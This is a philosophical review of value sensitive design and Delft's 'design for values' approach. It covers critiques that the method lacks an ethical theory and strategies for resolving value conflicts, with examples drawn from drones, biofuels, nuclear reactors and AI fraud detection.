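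Jacobs admits that conflicts remain a challenge for her method, as they do for VSD. She claims more success with two other problems, because a team that adopts Nussbaum's list has declared its moral commitments and has a standard other than what stakeholders want. That claim seems right, so Jacobs's use of the theory does more to answer Manders-Huits's complaints about which values count than the one about ranking them. Jacobs hasn't tested the method on a real design.

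### Care, deliberation and virtue

Aimee van Wynsberghe, a philosopher who works on robots in health care, instead took her standards from care ethics, which treats good care as a matter of relationships and practices. Following the political theorist Joan Tronto, she asks whether a robot helps carers to be attentive, responsible, competent and responsive to the person they look after. For example, a machine that lifts patients by itself removes a moment of contact between nurse and patient, while one that the nurse operates preserves it. These standards suit a hospital ward better than Nussbaum's general list does, but they would be harder to apply to a search engine.

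Cenci and Cawthorne (2020), in *Refining Value Sensitive Design*, object to theories that come with a list of values. They regard Nussbaum's list as paternalistic because a philosopher wrote it without involving the people affected. They prefer Sen, who declined to fix a list and left the choice to public reasoning. They hold that a value belongs in a design if the people concerned have selected it through fair and open deliberation.

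Cenci and Cawthorne studied a drone that carried blood samples between the city of Pucallpa and the village of Masisea in the Peruvian Amazon. They inferred its makers' values from the organisation's published mission and redesigned the drone on paper, ranking health first, material welfare second and the environment third. Based on that ranking, they replaced the electric motors with a combustion engine, which would make the drone twice as fast but more polluting. A different ranking would have led to a different design, and VSD gave them no basis for choosing between rankings.

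Nobody had consulted the villagers either. The drone threatened the income of the boat operators who had carried the samples, and people might have preferred a road or a bridge. Cenci and Cawthorne suppose that 80% of the locals depended on the boats, and say that in that case a drone service could hardly go ahead. But the patients waiting for a diagnosis might be a small minority, and they have a strong claim too. A fair procedure would have to protect them from being outvoted, and deciding how much protection to give them requires moral judgment.

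Jacobs replies that Nussbaum made her list abstract on purpose, so that citizens could fill in the details, and left it open to revision. Jacobs recommends that designers let interviews and public debate influence their theory while keeping the right to reject what they hear. This makes the list less paternalistic, although the designers still make the final decision.

*Moving from value sensitive design to virtuous practice design* (Reijers and Gordijn, 2019) proposes starting from virtues instead of values. Jacobs (2020) explains in the slides *VSD the Virtues* that VSD intervenes mainly in the technology, and virtue ethics in the practice where people use it. A team working on the chatbot might ask whether it makes people more honest about their feelings or less patient with their friends. *Combinatory and Complementary Practices of Values and Virtues in Design* (Umbrello, 2020) answers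 that designers can do this within VSD, so they don't have to choose between the two. Umbrello may well be right, but a virtue-based approach is no more likely to rank values for them, since honesty and kindness can conflict just as privacy and health can.

### Justifying the theory

With so many theories to choose from, whoever picks one has to justify the choice. Jacobs, for instance, prefers Nussbaum to Sen because she thinks VSD needs substantive moral commitments, but she says she accepts this need "at face value". Cenci and Cawthorne think a sound procedure is enough. A designer can't settle their dispute by consulting Nussbaum's theory, since that theory is what they disagree about. There is also a risk that a team will first decide what to build and then look for a theory that permits it.

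This objection isn't fatal, because every justification has to stop somewhere. A team that says it starts from Nussbaum's list gives its critics something specific to dispute, unlike a team that says only that it considered everyone's values. But this benefit comes from stating the theory openly, so even a bad theory could provide it.

Bednar and Spiekermann (2022), in *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy*, tested what happens when designers use three ethical theories, with 71 master's students of information systems as participants. In the first semester, 24 students analysed a smart teddy bear and 12 an app for bicycle couriers, both fictitious. In the next, 35 students worked in pairs on a real start-up's telemedicine platform. After about six hours of teaching on the theories, the students answered a question based on each, always in the same order.

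| Theory | What the students looked for | Ideas about values or virtues | Different values and virtues found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | good and bad consequences for stakeholders | 583 | 78 |
| Virtue ethics | effects on stakeholders' character | 386 | 79 |
| Deontology | personal maxims, fit to be universal laws, that the technology would support or harm | 295 | 74 |

The students produced 1,471 ideas, of which 1,264 concerned values or virtues. The kinds of ideas varied with the theory they used. Virtues made up 66% of the ideas from virtue ethics, including the courage a child might lose by always having the bear for company. Deontology produced the largest share of values that are good in themselves, at 57%, and utilitarianism the largest share of values that are useful for something else, at 47%. The same gaps appeared with all three theories. About half of the ideas concerned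 individuals, only about a tenth concerned society, and hardly any concerned the natural environment.

These results support using more than one theory to look for values, but the design leaves some doubts. Deontology came last, when the students had already listed their most obvious ideas, and they often repeated values such as privacy. Order probably doesn't fully explain why deontology yielded the fewest ideas, because it also did so in a pilot study where it came second. Unsurprisingly, students who were asked about character came up with virtues. No group used ordinary VSD, so the study can't show that any of the theories improves on the method Manders-Huits criticised. Experienced engineers might also answer differently from students.

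For the fifth complaint, the main limitation is that the students only had to find values and never had to give one up. Bednar and Spiekermann conclude that the theories complement each other rather than compete. That is plausible for listing values, since a list can get longer, but less plausible for Jacobs's chatbot, where a deontologist might refuse to let anyone read a patient's messages and a utilitarian might want a nurse to read them all.

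## How do Delft researchers handle value conflicts without a single ethical theory?

Philosophers at Delft mostly try to handle such conflicts without first choosing between deontology and utilitarianism. Van de Poel (2024) defends this in *Design for values*, replying directly to Manders-Huits. The title is Delft's umbrella term for VSD and related methods of building moral values into design. He notes that other critics made the opposite complaint, that VSD assumes too many universal values. He suspects that both complaints reflect the broader difficulty that designers work among people who disagree about values and are often unsure themselves what is right. He therefore thinks it undesirable for the approach to commit to one moral theory.

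Friedman and Hendry defended VSD in much the same way, but in both cases each team still has to justify its own choices. Van de Poel therefore needs to show that a team can do this without an ethical theory.

### Deciding which values count

In *Computer Ethics and Moral Methodology*, Van den Hoven argues that the best way to justify moral judgments about computing is "wide reflective equilibrium", a method associated with the political philosopher John Rawls. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Reflective Equilibrium* describes the method as working back and forth among our considered judgments, comparing our judgments about cases with our principles and adjusting either until they fit. In the wide version, we also consider rival moral theories and relevant facts.

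The designers of the aneurysm system, for example, might start with the principle of collecting as little personal data as possible. They might also judge that patients should be able to say what they want from life, which requires more data. So they could revise the principle to allow any data that a patient has agreed to share for a stated purpose. Then they would test the new principle on other cases, such as a bookshop customer who clicks "agree" without reading, and revise it again if it gives the wrong result.

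Van den Hoven likes reflective equilibrium because it doesn't reduce moral decisions to something like an algorithm, yet still requires people to justify them publicly. Manders-Huits mentions it only briefly, and objects that, like the founders' "middle position" on universal values, it is contested for its lack of clarity. Her example of human dignity shows why this matters. People who believe that women and men have different kinds of dignity could bring their principles and judgments into perfect agreement. Considering rival theories would make that belief harder to sustain, but they might still keep it. Still, reflective equilibrium justifies a choice better than a survey does, because the team has to give reasons that outsiders can challenge.

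Van de Poel applies a similar idea to stakeholders. He holds that values are what we have reason to value, so a team can't simply accept the values stakeholders state. Discrimination, for example, isn't valuable just because some people find it important to treat others differently because of their race or gender. He also doesn't want designers or their clients to decide alone. He recommends "collective moral deliberation", in which the participants examine the stated values and remain open to ones that no stakeholder mentioned. For this he cites a 2010 paper he wrote with Sjoerd Zwart on reflective equilibrium in research networks.

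The university's Delft Design for Values Institute, in *What is Design for Values?*, likewise asks for designs that are both socially accepted, meaning that the relevant stakeholders accept them, and morally acceptable, meaning that they respect all the relevant moral values. The institute doesn't cite Manders-Huits here, but its distinction closely resembles hers between descriptive and normative values. The institute defines a moral value as one that there are moral reasons to promote. This excludes racist values, but people who disagree about what counts as a moral reason will also disagree about which values are moral.

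In *Design Methods in Design for Values* (2014), a chapter she wrote with Pieter Vermaas, Paul Hekkert and Nynke Tromp for a Delft-edited handbook, Manders-Huits returned to the question of who supplies the values. She and her co-authors distinguish user-driven methods, in which users introduce the values, from designer-driven methods, in which designers and their clients do. They examine two designer-driven methods, Vision in Product design and Social Implication Design. They find that existing methods serve the values of users and society, which are only sometimes moral values. Once people recognise that a designer is designing for moral values, they argue, the designer becomes responsible for the product's moral values and should make them transparent to clients and users. Manders-Huits had asked for similar openness in 2010. Transparency allows clients to object to a product's values,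 but the designer still needs an argument to answer them.

### From values to design requirements

Suppose a team designing a health app has agreed that privacy matters. Van de Poel describes three conceptions of privacy, each of which would lead to a different design. If privacy is secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible and delete it after a while. If it is control, users need a way to choose who sees which data, and to change those choices later. If it is "contextual integrity", Helen Nissenbaum's term for information flowing according to the norms of a setting, the app might send data to a doctor but never to an employer. These conceptions are far more useful to a designer than the brief definitions Manders-Huits criticised, though the team still needs a reason to prefer one.

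Van de Poel proposes a *values hierarchy* for turning values into something engineers can build. It has three levels: values, norms and design requirements. A norm states what respecting or pursuing a value involves in a particular context, and a design requirement makes the norm specific enough to build. In *Engineering and Social Responsibility*, van de Poel, Taebi and de Wildt (2020) give an example from nuclear power. The value of non-proliferation can lead to a requirement that a reactor produce no material for weapons, or at least none that is easy to separate. A pebble-bed reactor produces plutonium, but inside coated pebbles from which it is hard to extract.

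Designers can also work up the hierarchy by asking what each requirement is for. This lets critics see where a questionable assumption entered the design. But the steps aren't logical deductions, because several norms can be reasonable interpretations of one value. The hierarchy therefore helps designers organise their justification, but it doesn't justify the design by itself.

### Four strategies and a case about fuel

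Like Manders-Huits, van de Poel separates conflicts between values from disagreements between people. He lists four main strategies for conflicts between values: optimising, satisficing, respecification and innovation. He has used biofuels to illustrate the last two, but the same example can show how all four would work. Replacing fossil fuels with biofuels can reduce greenhouse gas emissions, which benefits future generations. But growing crops for fuel competes with growing food, which raises food prices for people alive now.

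*Optimising* means looking for the best overall option by making the values comparable. In a cost-benefit analysis, a team would put a price on each tonne of carbon dioxide and on the harm from dearer food. If it could only rank the fuels separately on each value, it would run into a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved about voting. With at least three options and two rankings, no general rule can turn every possible set of rankings into a consistent overall ranking while meeting three modest conditions:

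- if every ranking puts one option above another, the overall ranking does too;
- the order of two options doesn't depend on whether a third is available;
- no single ranking always determines the result.

The philosopher Maarten Franssen argued in 2005 that Arrow's theorem applies to design criteria as well as to voters. Designers can avoid the problem by expressing every criterion in money, but someone has to set the prices, and the calculation can't justify them. Those prices determine how much hunger a cut in emissions is worth.

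*Satisficing* means setting a minimum threshold for each value and accepting any option that meets them all. The team might require a certain cut in emissions and a limit on the rise in food prices. If several fuels pass, it still has to choose between them, and if none passes, it has to relax a threshold or give up. A threshold can be well justified, for example by a duty not to let people go hungry, but satisficing doesn't provide that justification.

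*Respecification* means interpreting a value differently, so that the requirements no longer conflict. Kozlovski (2022) recounts in *Parity and the Resolution of Value Conflicts in Design* that van de Poel suggested changing the requirement of "no competition" with food production to "minimise competition". A team could then choose second-generation biofuels, which compete with food much less than the first generation.

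This looks more like a compromise than a new interpretation. The surest way to minimise competition with food is to make no biofuel, so the new requirement makes sense only if the team has already decided to make some. The team needs to justify that decision, especially to people who will pay more for bread. Van de Poel says a new specification must be adequate and still respect the underlying value, but his 2024 chapter gives no test for this.

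*Innovation* means inventing an option that avoids the conflict. Van de Poel suggested a third generation of biofuels, made from algae and bacteria. A well-known Dutch example is the Eastern Scheldt, an estuary that engineers planned to close off after the flood of 1953. Closing it would have protected people but damaged a valuable tidal habitat, so the Dutch built a barrier that normally stays open and closes when a flood threatens.

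Successful innovation is the best answer to a value conflict because it leaves the team with a much smaller sacrifice to justify. But researchers were still developing the algae fuels when Kozlovski wrote, and a team that needs fuel now has to choose from what already exists.

### When stakeholders disagree

Van de Poel recommends other strategies when the conflict is between people. Stakeholders can negotiate, but he warns that a compromise may favour the powerful over marginalised groups and future generations. They can also deliberate and aim for what Rawls called an "overlapping consensus". In design, this means agreeing on requirements while still disagreeing somewhat about the values behind them. For instance, a religious patient and a secular one could both want encrypted medical records, even if they have different views of why privacy matters.

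He also recommends *value dams and flows*, a method that Miller, Friedman and their colleagues published in 2007. Designers survey stakeholders about possible features. A "dam" is a feature that even a small group strongly opposes, and a "flow" is one that a large percentage of stakeholders want for reasons connected with their values. Designers try to avoid the dams and include the flows.

Miller and colleagues used this method on a system for sharing computer code within a company. Some employees strongly objected to having their searches recorded, so this was a privacy dam. Many wanted to know how often others used their contributions and how users ranked them, so these features were flows. The team decided to record how often people used the code and to rank content, but not to record who searched for what.

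The method protects minorities better than a majority vote would, because a small group can block a feature that harms it. However, managers who strongly objected to a privacy safeguard could block the safeguard too. Kozlovski worries that designers who rely on the survey will mistake what stakeholders prefer for what they ought to do. Manders-Huits makes the same objection to VSD's empirical work. The code-sharing team's choice seems sensible because employees have a legitimate interest in private searches. Their survey answers only helped the team notice that interest.

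### Values without a common scale

Kozlovski, a philosopher at the University of Zurich, cites Manders-Huits's complaint that VSD lacks an ethical theory, but doubts that adding one would be enough, because he thinks some values are *incommensurable*, meaning that no single unit can measure them. We can measure the heights of two trees in metres, but there are no "Justones" for measuring how just two policies are. People may still be able to tell that one policy is more just, so incommensurable options can sometimes be compared.

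He illustrates the problem with a comparison of three future reactors by Behnam Taebi and Jan Leen Kloosterman, which van de Poel and colleagues reproduce:

| Value | High-temperature pebble-bed reactor | Gas-cooled fast reactor | Molten salt reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | ++ | − | + |
| Security (mainly non-proliferation) | + | − | − |
| Sustainability (mainly lasting fuel supplies) | − | + | ++ |
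| Economic viability | + | 0 | − |

The signs compare the reactors on one value at a time, so adding them up would not show which reactor is best overall. Kozlovski simplifies the case to two reactors and two values. He imagines that the pebble-bed reactor scores 8 for security and 4 for sustainability, and the molten salt reactor 3 and 9. If the values are incommensurable, points for one cannot be converted into points for the other. If a security score of 3 were unacceptable, the pebble-bed reactor would be the better choice. Otherwise, perhaps neither reactor is better overall.

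They don't seem exactly equal either. If they were, a tiny improvement to one, such as a slightly lower price, should make it the better choice, and that seems implausible.

Kozlovski argues that incommensurability undermines van de Poel's method because a team may find two acceptable specifications, or two promising innovations, and have no grounds for choosing between them. Van Wynsberghe's care-based version of VSD faces the same problem because its four standards of good care can conflict. Kozlovski's objection applies to any theory with several basic values. A utilitarian would avoid it by claiming that welfare is the only basic value, but would then have to defend that claim to people who reject it.

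His own solution comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who calls options like the two reactors "on a par", meaning that neither is better, they aren't equal, and people have sufficient reason to choose either. Chang holds that people can then create a new reason by committing themselves, just as promising to meet a friend for lunch creates a reason to turn up. A society could commit itself to a green identity and so make the molten salt reactor the rational choice. Kozlovski denies that this would let people justify anything they like, because a commitment counts only when the ordinary reasons don't settle the choice.

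But it is hard to know when they have. The pebble-bed reactor also does better on safety and economic viability, which Kozlovski leaves out of his simplified version. It might still not be better overall, since sustainability might outweigh the other three values, but people have more to argue about before they declare a tie.

Parity may explain why a team has no decisive argument, but it doesn't give the team a right to choose for others. Kozlovski suggests that the people affected by the choice should generally make the commitment. For a news feed, these might be individual users, each of whom could choose between an algorithm that shows diverse opinions and one that shows agreeable ones. This is harder for a reactor, because most of the people its waste could affect can't commit to anything yet. Van de Poel and colleagues note that waste from current reactors stays radiotoxic for several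 hundred thousand years.

### Setting limits in advance for AI

Umbrello and van de Poel (2021), in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, reduce the number of trade-offs by treating some values as limits. They propose three changes to VSD because systems that learn from data can develop in ways their designers didn't foresee. For example, a tax office might remove ethnicity from a fraud-detection program and find that postcodes act as a substitute. Even after the office removes postcodes, the program could learn a biased rule that nobody can easily detect.

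First, they add seven existing principles of "AI for social good" to the values hierarchy as norms. These include testing a system in small steps, protecting privacy and avoiding biased data. They also extend VSD to cover the system's whole life, so that designers keep monitoring it and redesign it if necessary.

In the remaining change, which matters most for value conflicts, Umbrello and van de Poel distinguish values that a design *promotes* from values that it must *respect*. Designers should pursue the promoted values, which come from the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, as far as possible. The values to respect set limits that any acceptable design must meet. They come from a European Union expert group and are human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability (roughly, that people can understand the system and someone is accountable for it). Designers add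 further values from the context and the stakeholders.

This arrangement partly ranks the values, since a team may not exceed a limit on unfairness to gain a little more public health. Umbrello and van de Poel call the limits "deontological", so they use part of an ethical theory without adopting all of it. But two limits can still conflict. For instance, checking a program for ethnic bias may require data about ethnicity that people would rather keep private. Umbrello and van de Poel also defend the UN goals as the best approximation of what "we collectively believe" to be valuable, which does not establish what people ought to value.

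They illustrate the approach with Corona Datenspende, a German app that collected health data from smartwatches and phones during the COVID-19 pandemic. They derive norms about privacy and fairness from the value of preventing harm, and then technical requirements from those norms. They did this after the app had come out, so the example shows how designers could use the approach but doesn't test whether it leads to better designs.

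### What happens in actual projects

Van de Poel admits there are few good examples of teams that designed for several values from start to finish and then systematically evaluated the result. He adds that nobody has a good method for checking whether a design embodies the intended values.

Cociancig and Heuer give the most recent account of what researchers do, at least for AI. They reviewed 37 studies that each applied at least one of VSD's three investigations to an AI system. They excluded studies that extended VSD or made it part of a new method, because they wanted to see how the original works. This rule would exclude the capability and care-based versions and Umbrello and van de Poel's, so the review can't show whether those remedies help.

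Thirty-four of the studies included a conceptual investigation and 21 included all three kinds, but only one reported repeating any. Researchers often wrote that they had done a "stakeholder analysis" but rarely explained how. Most also said little about how they turned values into design requirements, although a few used a values hierarchy. Some teams may have done more than they reported, but readers can't check this.

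Resolving tensions between values, such as safety and privacy, is a stated aim of the conceptual investigation, but researchers also rarely used an explicit method for it. One exception was a study of autonomous military systems by Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, who asked participants to weigh values and used the answers to rank them. The procedure is clear, but it ranks values by people's preferences, and someone still has to argue that a military system ought to follow the ranking.

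Only two of the 37 studies derived their values from an explicit ethical theory, one about rational autonomy and the other about meaningful human control over machines. Cociancig and Heuer conclude that, in practice, adding a theory only replaces VSD's list of values with another list and a way to prioritise it. They present this as a modest result, but Manders-Huits said VSD lacked a way to prioritise values.
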